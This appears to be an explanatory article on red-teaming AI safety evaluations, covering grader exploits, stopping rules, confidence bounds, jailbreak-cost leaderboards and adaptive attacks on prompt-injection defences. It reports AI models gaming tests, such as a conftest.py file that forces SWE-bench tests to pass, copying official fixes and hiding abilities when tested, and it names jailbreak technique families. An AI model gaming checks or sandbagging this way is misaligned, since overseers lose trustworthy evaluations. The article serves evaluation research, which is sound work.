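# When to Stop Red-Teaming a Safety Evaluation

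## Safety evaluations, gaming and the decision to stop searching

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has some property that bears on harm, such as refusing to help with a weapon or lacking the skill to break into a computer network. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes such evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence. The results are worth little if a model, or the company that trained it, can score well without the model having the property. Testers therefore look for ways to do this, fix the ones they find and look again. Eventually a search finds nothing, and someone must decide whether to stop and how strong a reason that is to trust the evaluation.

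### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has four parts. The tasks are what the model has to do, such as answer a question, respond to a harmful request or repair a faulty program. The environment is where it does them. A chatbot's environment may be only a text window, while an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) works inside a computer with files, programs and sometimes internet access. The grader turns the model's behaviour into a score, and may be a set of software tests, a script that looks for a certain answer, a second model or a person. The reported conclusion is what a laboratory concludes from the scores, such as that the model is safe enough to release.

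The conclusion goes well beyond the scores to how the model will behave in use, under conditions that the test did not include. According to Kaur, this inference requires enough trials to separate a real difference from chance, test inputs that resemble those the model will receive after release, and good behaviour that extends beyond the prompts tested. A flawed grader undermines the inference at an earlier step, because the scores then fail to describe even what happened in the test.

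*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a presentation on faults in tests of AI agents, lists a very simple example. On τ-bench, which sets agents tasks in simulated customer service, an agent could pass by doing nothing. This could happen when a customer asks for a refund that the rules don't allow. The correct outcome is that the customer's records stay unchanged, so a grader that inspects only the records would pass both an agent that read the rules and refused and an agent that never acted.

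### Three ways of gaming

Gaming an evaluation means scoring well on it without having the property it is meant to measure. An exploit is a specific way of gaming an evaluation that someone has shown to work. Neither word implies a motive, since an agent can pass by doing nothing, without any plan to cheat.

The most direct way to game an evaluation is to exploit its grader. SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, gives a model a real bug report and asks for a fix. The grader applies the fix to an isolated copy of the project and runs the project's tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how nine lines of code can pass almost every task. Before running the tests, the grader restores a fixed list of test files but leaves any other file the model has added. The testing program automatically loads any file named conftest.py in the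 project's main folder. A model can therefore add one that changes every test result to a pass, and the grader accepts those results.

Models find such routes without a human attacker guiding them. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's history.

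Careful grader design makes gaming harder but may not prevent it. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) describes a grader that required evidence that the model had done the work, so a leaked answer alone would not earn a pass. An independent reviewer then tried to make the finished grader accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and succeeded six times. Flawed evaluations can also understate what a model can do. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post on the ddkang blog, reports that OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, understated agents' performance by 28% in absolute terms because it relied partly on outdated websites. In a test of a dangerous skill, a grader that rejects correct work makes a model look safer than it is.

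A developer can also train a model to pass the test. If the prompts or close copies enter the training data, the model may learn to refuse those wordings and little else, and the score will then mislead even if the grader makes no mistakes. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from robustly avoiding the harm, and cites published attacks that get around refusals by putting the request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or placing it inside a role-play.

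Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use, for example by hiding an ability. This can happen even when the grader works and no prompts have leaked. Each of these problems needs its own search. Fresh prompts will expose a memorised refusal but won't fix a broken grader, and a repaired grader will still score behaviour that the model shows only because it recognises the test.

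### Red-teaming and the empty search

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The US military used the term by the 1960s for exercises that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour (Feffer, Sinha et al., *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024), and computer security later adopted it. In AI, it usually means trying to draw harmful output from a model. A red team can also attack an evaluation by trying to produce a score that the model has not earned. An attempt is one try at an exploit, and a campaign is one attacker's whole search from a fresh start, in which later attempts may build on earlier ones.

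An evaluation resists gaming only if no exploit works, so a single working exploit refutes the claim that it does. A thousand failed attempts do not establish the claim, because the next might succeed, or a cleverer attacker might have succeeded immediately. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that observation can show that a computer system is insecure but never that an arbitrary system is secure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this point to AI and advises readers to treat red-teaming results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

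The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned that testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes the exception he allowed: if a program accepts only a finite set of inputs, one can try them all. This is seldom possible when evaluating language models, since the possible responses are practically endless. A systematic check can miss defects even in a small, fixed set of tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an automated audit that flagged 14 of 34 tasks. People then reviewed all 34 by hand, confirmed 12 of the 14, and found defects the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible correct answers.

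Herley also concludes that new information can always justify adding a defensive measure, but no observation can justify removing one. The same is true of red-teaming, because finding an exploit is a reason to keep looking, and failing to find one never proves that further searching is pointless. The reason to stop must therefore come from elsewhere, such as a comparison of costs or a more modest claim.

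The asymmetry applies to the claim that no exploit exists, but not to more modest claims, such as that fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeds. A single success in 10,000 attempts does not refute that claim, and a long run of failures can strongly support it. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, arguing that they are informative about some claims and that it is the testers' job to say which.

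### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises, on models that included GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2, and 104 research papers. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people more than they protect them.

In practice, the six exercises used the name "red-teaming" for very different activities. Some teams consisted of chosen experts, some of crowdworkers or visitors to a public event, and some of language models. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept probing the same area of risk because harmful output came easily there, so harder areas may have gone untested. Two other exercises lasted six to seven months. All six uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Developers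 proposed or made repairs instead, though outsiders often could not judge whether these were adequate. Specific examples of the findings were published for only half of the exercises, and the full cost was reported for none.

The study relies on what companies chose to disclose about early exercises. It does not condemn red-teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A release after a flaw is found does not prove negligence either, if the developer has dealt with the flaw. The criticism applies most strongly when a red team reports no flaws. A reader who learns only that the team has finished does not know what it looked for, how hard it tried or why it stopped.

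### Stopping too early and searching too long

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the search ends and someone gives a verdict. It can end the search too early and miss an exploit that more work would have found. The evaluation then goes into use with that flaw, an unsafe model may pass, and everyone who relies on the score may wrongly treat the model as safe. A rule can also keep the search going after it has stopped being worthwhile. That uses money, computing time and skilled people who could be attacking another evaluation, and it delays any release that depends on the verdict.

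Kaur uses the relative severity of the two errors to set a threshold for release. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model one hundred times as bad as a needless delay, it should accept release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100. If the odds start out even, the test results have to lower them a hundredfold. Rarer harms take more testing to rule out. A model that produces harm on one prompt in 100 has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 independent prompts without doing so. For a model that produces harm on one prompt in 10,000, the same assurance takes 29,956 prompts.

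The hundredfold ratio is a judgement, and the parties may not share it. A developer bears much of the loss from a delay, while the harm from an unsafe release may fall largely on other people. This is a good reason to settle the rule before anyone sees the results.

### Three rules in common use

Searches tend to end, whether or not anyone says so, because the budget ran out, nothing new had turned up for a while, or the results reached a stated level of evidence. Researchers have compared such stopping rules closely in medicine and neighbouring fields, where reviewers screen thousands of papers to find the relevant ones for a systematic review. Software puts the papers most likely to be relevant first, and the reviewers hope to stop before reading them all. As in red-teaming, stopping rules matter because nobody knows how much remains to be found.

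The budget rule is the easiest to follow. Feffer and colleagues' crowdworkers worked under a version of it, with a fixed time for each task. The rule's weakness is that we learn nothing about the evaluation from the search ending, because it would have ended at the same time even if the last hour had produced five exploits.

A rule that stops the search after a run of failed attacks at least takes the search's results into account. Wang and colleagues' automated system, which alternately attacks and patches a benchmark, stops when the attacker can no longer produce a working exploit or when only a redesign would help. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, find the same idea promising in document screening but object that it ignores uncertainty and gives no principled way to choose the length of the run. A low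 rate of relevant papers can also leave many unfound. If 2% of the unread papers are relevant, stopping misses 20 papers in a pile of 1,000 and 200 in a pile of 10,000. In red-teaming, a run of failures is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the evaluation has no flaws left or that the attacker has run out of ideas.

Under an evidence rule, the search continues until the results support a stated claim with stated confidence. For literature reviews, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen stop reading papers in the order the software ranks them and draw a random sample from the unread ones. They end the search once they can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the review has found less than 95% of the relevant papers. On test datasets, this still saved 17% of the work on average. *AdaStop* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, offers cautious testers a similar option, which is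 to stop when the upper limit of the estimated fault rate falls below a threshold. This makes premature stops rarer but uses up the testing budget faster.

Formal stopping rules still trade missed records against extra work. *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (2026) compared 15 stopping methods on 81 datasets. Almost all either missed relevant records or gave up much of the possible saving in work, and the only one that reliably met its target stopped late. Many reviewers do not report their rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) found that of 96 reviews that let software exclude papers unread, 57 did not specify when the software took over. Red teams start from a worse position than reviewers because they have no list of all possible exploits, whereas reviewers can draw a random sample from a finite set of papers.

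### Rates, bounds and independence

An evidence rule for red-teaming depends on a few ideas from probability. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which an attack works, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published account of its model Claude 2. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2% per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

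An observed rate is only an estimate of the underlying rate. An upper confidence bound is an upper limit on the underlying rate, calculated so that it would be too low in at most a stated share of repeated tests, usually 5%. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, the observed rate is zero, but the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. With 2,100 such prompts, the bound falls to 0.14%, and more prompts would lower it further but never to zero.

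The bound applies only to more trials of the same kind. Kaur points out that a clean result on one population of prompts puts no limit on harm in another without a further assumption linking the test to the outside world. A strong attacker could therefore immediately defeat a system that has a low bound against a weak one.

Trials are independent when the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another, as with tosses of a fair coin. Twenty-five rewordings of one request are not independent, since a model that refuses the first will probably refuse many of the others. Under a standard correction that Kaur describes, even a mild correlation of 0.1 within families of 25 prompts makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

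Attempts that build on one another are even less independent. If an expert sends a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial means starting afresh with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Evaluators who count the probes separately report one failed campaign as a hundred failures, which Kaur considers the most likely way for them to misuse this kind of calculation in their own favour.

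## Stating the claim before the search begins

The claim that an evaluation resists gaming is too vague to test. One team may mean that no exploit exists, while another may mean only that its staff looked for a week and found nothing. Even a precise-looking number has this problem. Kaur points out that a measured rate of harm depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how testers draw their samples. Changing any of the last four changes the number, even though the model stays the same.

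### Five parts of a testable claim

Before a team can test such a claim, it has to decide who the attacker is, what they can see, what resources they may use, what counts as a successful exploit, who judges success, and what success rate is tolerable.

The attacker might be a model that finds a shortcut by accident, an outside researcher, or a developer whose product launch depends on the score. These attackers differ in skill and persistence, so one's failure is weak evidence that the others would fail.

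The outcome may depend on what the attacker can see. Anyone who reads the grader's source code can see the SWE-bench flaw that Wang and colleagues exploited, but an attacker with only the task text would have to guess it. An attacker who gets a score after every submission can also tell which changes brought a pass closer.

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can make many attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, includes a red-teaming contest from November 2026 in which participants broke the most resistant model on 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

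The tolerable rate of exploits depends on how people will use the result. One exploitable task in 500 does little damage in a ranking of programming tools, but even one exploit that works every time is too many in a test that decides whether a company may release a model with dangerous biological knowledge.

The definition of success must also require that the evaluation still accepts honest work. Otherwise, a grader that fails every answer would qualify, since nobody can game it. A model that refuses every request avoids giving harmful help in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that accounts for this by scoring models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones.

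### No exploit, a low rate or a high cost

The strongest form of the claim is that no exploit exists. A search can only refute this, so support has to come from a proof or an argument about the evaluation's design. For example, the SWE-bench grader could copy only the model's changes to the program's own source files into a fresh environment. A conftest.py file that the model added would then never reach the testing program. If the copying works as intended, this argument rules out every attack by that route, including untried ones. It doesn't rule out attacks by other routes, such as code in the source files that tampers with the tests while they run. Such an argument is hard to make when the grader is a language model, because inspecting its design doesn't show which answers will fool it.

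A more modest claim is that a specified attacker succeeds less often than a specified rate. A search with enough independent trials can support this directly. Gray Swan reports results in this form for models released in November 2026. The chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures compare the models under the same attacks, but they don't show how either would fare against an attacker who had a month to try.

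The claim can also be that breaking the evaluation costs more than a stated sum. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) traces this idea to classical computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the computing effort an adversary needs to breach it. On this view, a defender should make attacks too expensive for realistic adversaries and doesn't need perfect robustness. A search can support a cost claim about the kind of attacker it simulated. Extending the claim to all attackers requires a separate argument that nobody has a cheaper method. The sum must also exceed what the attacker stands to gain, which could be millions of dollars for a developer whose launch depends on a score.

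### Measuring what an attack costs

The simplest measure divides the attacker's total effort by the number of successes. *TRACE* (2026) expresses this as the average budget per harmful behaviour divided by the attack success rate, here the share of behaviours that the attacker elicits. If an attacker uses 20 queries on each behaviour and elicits a tenth of the behaviours, each success takes an average of 200 queries. *TRACE* then divides this result by the equivalent figure for the same model without the defence. If a success against the undefended model takes 25 queries, the defence has increased the effort per success eightfold. CSET likewise suggests including an unguarded version of the model in red-teaming exercises that test a model's defences. When no attack succeeds, the formula divides by zero, and testers can at best give a lower limit on the effort a success would take.

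Researchers also measure attack effort in different units. *Risk Under Pressure* counts arithmetic operations, and finds that the number needed to breach a model varies up to about fivefold with the category of harm. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although the testers still broke every system they tried. Measuring hours of work leaves out the price of tools and computing, and counting operations leaves out the attacker's skill.

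### A worked case: FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published a leaderboard that ranks AI models by the cost of jailbreaking them, that is, getting past the safeguards that stop them from giving dangerous help. The leaderboard's attacks target models rather than graders, but a claim about the cost of attacking a grader would need the same parts.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, such as role-play, encoding the request and appealing to a false authority, largely from public sources. They used these to build 1,500 attacks, of which 1,000 were random combinations and 500 were composed by an experienced red-teamer. They tested every model with the same attacks, the same 360 harmful requests and the same automated graders. There were 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological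 and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from that domain if it worked on fewer than half. The remaining attacks went through a second screen of 24 requests before the testers tried them on all 72.

| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
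|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The two models that withstood the attacks went through the first screen at a medium reasoning setting, while the other two ran at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting should have made the first two easier to jailbreak.

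The $58 and $278 figures are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be versions of the same idea, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first one. They multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of attacks the attacker would try and the number of attempts per attack, with a correction for near-duplicates.

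The cost of breaking a model depends heavily on the assumed attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24 for cyber requests to Grok 4.5. In the full report, an attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests before testing it fully pays $206, and one who skips the screen pays $954. The models ranked in the same order at every setting tested, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price. The prices also depend on what a provider charges for access. A company that doubled its fees would double the cost of breaking its model without improving its safeguards.

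Two models withstood every attack, which left no successes to average, so the lower limit on an attacker's spending is calculated from the number of failures. After 1,000 independent failures, the 95% upper bound on the share of working attacks is about 3 in 1,000. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least 333 tries on average. Timm and colleagues price those tries at $14,200 per domain and conclude, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation only bounds the average cost, and some attackers will be lucky. If 3 in 1,000 attacks did work, about a quarter of attackers would find one within 100 tries.

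The $14,200 figure also depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Twice as many failed attacks would have roughly doubled it, even with the same models. "Held" therefore means that no attack in this set reached the 75% bar. An attack that worked on 70% of requests would have counted as a failure. The set also excluded attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which the researchers say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the result is not a certificate of safety.

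### How vague criteria distort the count

CSET notes that testers have not agreed on what it means to "break" a model. The consequences can be large. *AISN #76* recounts that the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, then lifted the restrictions at the end of the month after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. FAR.AI would have counted that jailbreak only if it had worked on three quarters of the requests in a domain.

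Judges can disagree even when they have written criteria. To check their automated graders, Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses, 100 of them from GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The graders marked two of those 100 as jailbroken, while the people marked five others. Reviewers then looked at all seven again without knowing the earlier verdicts and decided that none was a jailbreak.

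Across the whole sample, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbreaks. The first screen alone produced 60,000 responses per model, so at that rate a model that was never jailbroken would still show about 1,400 apparent successes. A team that counted each of these as a jailbreak would wrongly fail a sound model. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak protects against this, because scattered false positives almost never reach it.

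The bar also makes it more harmful for graders to miss real jailbreaks. They missed 23.6% overall and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and fall below the bar. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, but this result deserves less trust than the others because of the missed jailbreaks. The ranking is probably still correct, since the check of 200 responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, found no confirmed jailbreak.

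Similar disputes arise over graders. IQuest-Coder-V1 copied official fixes, which do repair the bugs. Someone who wants to know whether the model can repair software will see an exploit in every copied fix, while someone who wants to know whether the software now works may see none.

A graded scale can separate trivial successes from serious ones. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. A team using such a scale must still decide which grade would refute its claim.

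### Registering the plan

Each of these choices lets people pick the answer they prefer after seeing the results. A critic of Grok 4.5 could quote $24 and its developer $954 from the same test. A team can dismiss an embarrassing exploit as too narrow to count, or, if it has found nothing, stop when its record looks best. Writing down the criteria, the budget and the stopping rule before the first attack removes most of this freedom, especially if someone outside the team holds a dated copy.

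Kaur compares this to medicine. Early drug approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, regulators came to require trials that were large enough for their purpose and registered in advance. Before running an evaluation, a laboratory can similarly calculate what it could show, and drop a claim that it lacks the resources to test.

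Suppose a company says that its programming benchmark "is robust to gaming". A testable version would be that an automated attacker, built on a named model, finds an exploit in fewer than one in ten campaigns. The attacker has the task text and the grader's source code, and sees its score after each submission. Each campaign has a budget of $500. A campaign succeeds if the grader passes a submission that two programmers both judge not to have earned the pass. The programmers work separately, use a written definition, and don't know the score.

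The company can now work out what the test will cost. If the true rate were one in ten, the chance of 29 failed campaigns in a row would be less than 5%, so the company could plan to stop after 29 failures or at the first confirmed exploit. That costs at most $14,500 plus the programmers' time. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in a hundred would take 299 failed campaigns and about $150,000. One success among the 29 would not prove that the rate is above one in ten, but the company would have to report that its evidence fell short of the standard it had set.

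Attackers may also find something the plan did not cover, such as a way to download the answers during the test. The company should fix the flaw and add a dated amendment to the plan, leaving the original criteria visible so readers can see what changed and when.

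## Choosing attackers that are strong enough

In the example above, the company would accept its benchmark after 29 failed campaigns, but a weak attacker could fail 29 times against a benchmark that a stronger one would break immediately. Researchers have seen this happen repeatedly in adversarial robustness, the study of how well AI systems withstand inputs meant to make them fail. One team publishes a defence that its own attacks couldn't break, and another team then breaks it, often with a variant of a known attack. The same can happen with graders, which must also withstand inputs meant to fool them.

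### How image defences failed

Much of the research in the 2010s concerned image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier give the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The usual method uses the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker shifts each pixel in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

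Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers argued that their methods withstood attackers who knew the whole system. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless to attackers, for example by adding a step that has no gradient or by altering each picture at random. Attacks that relied on the gradient failed, although pictures that would fool the program still existed. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients and averaged over the randomness, which broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

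One of these defences randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier with an accuracy of 32.8%, and they dismissed a more thorough attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to zero. Only two defences kept the accuracy their designers had reported under the new attacks, and both involved training the classifier on attacked pictures.

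After this, researchers came to expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, but many did this testing badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences, even though the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

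### Signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues also described five signs that an attack is failing because it is too weak. Each is based on the idea that an attacker with more freedom or information should do at least as well as one with less.

- An attack that may change the picture without limit fails to reach 100% success. It could replace the picture entirely, so any failure means that the attack is faulty.
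- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- An attack that takes one step beats an attack that takes many.
- An attacker who sees only the program's outputs beats one who can inspect its workings.
- Random guessing finds successes that the guided search missed.

Evaluators can use these signs to spot a bad test without inventing a better attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applies similar checks to Sabre, a published defence that broke once one line of its code was fixed. In Sabre's original evaluation, the classifier was more accurate under a 100-step attack than under a single-step one, which its designers should have taken as a warning. They also tried no adaptive attack, and they reported 30% accuracy for a rival method when the correct figure was over 90%.

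A test that shows none of the five signs may still be weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had begun to treat the signs as conclusive, although some defences that hide the gradient show none of them.

### Twelve defences for language models

Many of the new defences built for language models aim to stop jailbreaks. Others aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent acts for the attacker. Designers often returned to weaker testing, using a fixed list of old attacks.

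*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences with four kinds of search. The first followed gradients. The second used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on the scores its attempts receive. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The fourth was a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 human participants. Against most of the 12 defences, attacks succeeded on over 90% of tasks, while most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because the attacking models sometimes found ways to earn a high score without breaking the defence.

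With no added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini withstood all the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test of AI agents, but the rewriting search broke it on 75% of tasks. Adding PromptGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, left both figures unchanged. Anyone who had tested the filter only on the fixed list would have seen a perfect score and could have wrongly credited the filter.

Knowing the defence's design also helped the attacker. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. A search given no information about MELON broke it on 76% of tasks, and one given a description of how it worked broke it on 95%.

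People did better than the automated search, although the comparison is rough. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attacked, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%, with up to 800 queries per combination. But the search ran only once on each, whereas many people tried. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed, even against defences that someone broke. When the defence repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, only two or three submissions in a thousand worked against GPT-5 Mini.

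Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets, and argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Athalye and colleagues also object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing. These positions are compatible with the idea that a defence need only make attacks too expensive, as long as testers state how much they claim an attack would cost and let the attacker spend at least that much. For example, a search that stops at $100 cannot support a claim about attackers with $10,000.

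Later work on web-browsing agents found much the same. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let an attacker revise a deceptive pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. The attack succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and against 11 for agents that also read the page's code.

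An adaptive attack can still be weak, however. *RATION* (2026) reports that an attack written by hand with knowledge of the defence succeeded less often than the benchmark's fixed attacks. This is probably because the benchmark's developers had already refined the fixed attacks against another agent.

### The filter that never leaked

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that held. The researchers gave a chatbot three secrets, including a database access ID, and set an automated attacker to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round and based later attempts on those that had come closest. The researchers counted a defence as broken when a single response scored at least 0.9 on their leak scale, which is the score for revealing all three secrets.

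| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages for attacks | 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Marking the user's messages as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt | 277 |
| Filtering the model's responses | did not break in 500 |
| All of these together | did not break in 500 |

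After 25 rounds, none of the five defenses that eventually broke had broken yet, but all had begun to leak, with highest scores between 0.05 and 0.7. The highest score against repeating the security rules was only 0.05 at that stage but 0.95 by round 277, so a tester with a budget of 250 attempts would have badly overrated that defense. In the longer runs, scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in one round, so a lack of progress was a poor reason to stop.

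The output filter compares each response with the developer's hidden instructions, which contain the secrets, and blocks any response that repeats part of them. Because the filter is ordinary code, an attacker can't persuade it to let a secret through, even after persuading the model to reveal one. It also has only a short, known text to look for. Screening the user's messages also relied partly on fixed rules, but those rules had to cover every possible wording of an attack, and this defense broke first.

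Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two set-ups that included the filter, but almost any attacker would have scored zero, because the filter and the program that scored the attacks both looked for exact matches. The filter blocked any response that repeated a secret word for word. If the model disguised the secret, for example by encoding it, the response could pass the filter, but the scorer would not count it as a leak. The researchers acknowledge that both programs miss encoded and paraphrased secrets.

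Even without any attacks, the code is good evidence for the narrow claim that no exact copy of a secret reaches the user. The attacks add little support for the broader claim that the secrets cannot get out. They also came from only six campaigns. (Six campaigns of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so the paper's total may refer to each set-up.) If each campaign is one trial, six failed campaigns give a 95% upper bound of 39% on the share of such campaigns that would succeed.

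The paper's conclusion that every defence relying on the model broke also needs qualifying. With the filter removed and all the other defences combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10, and leaking a single secret would have scored 0.30. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

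### What automated attackers add and miss

Even after thousands of attempts, an automated attacker's failures are weak evidence that the target is safe if the attacker is much less capable than the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the attackers' safety training so that they would not refuse to attack. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target outscored the attacker on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Four early Llama models resisted better than their scores predicted, which suggests that heavy safety training can partly make up for lower ability. An attacker that was strong enough for last year's model may be too weak for a more capable model this year, even if the new model has just as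 many flaws.

Progress in automating attacks has weakened the claim Tramèr and colleagues made in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles attacks from common parts. On 10 of 24 image defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more successful attacks than the best standard tool, and it did about as well or better on the rest. By 2026, AI agents could design the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent with a library of existing methods created new ones that succeeded on up to 80% of harmful requests against an OpenAI safety model, while existing methods reached at most 50%. The paper proposes this kind of search as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

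OpenAI has gone further and trained a model specifically to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker and several defending models train against one another, using about as much computing as one of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker can test draft attacks on its target and revise them before submitting one.

The researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten separate data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

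Human attackers are still needed. Nasr and colleagues warn that the average result in an open competition can understate what skilled attackers achieve. Wallace and colleagues themselves note that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not considered. GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that use images or several turns of conversation, so its failure to find a successful attack in those areas is weaker evidence that the target is robust.

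OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded against the new model on less than 4% of attempts in the competition scenarios. Part of that improvement may be specific to GPT-Red's methods. A better test uses a held-out attacker, one that wasn't used to find or fix the flaws. GPT-5.6 withstood every human attack from the 2025 competition, but nobody had adapted those attacks to the new model. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on types of task kept out of training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

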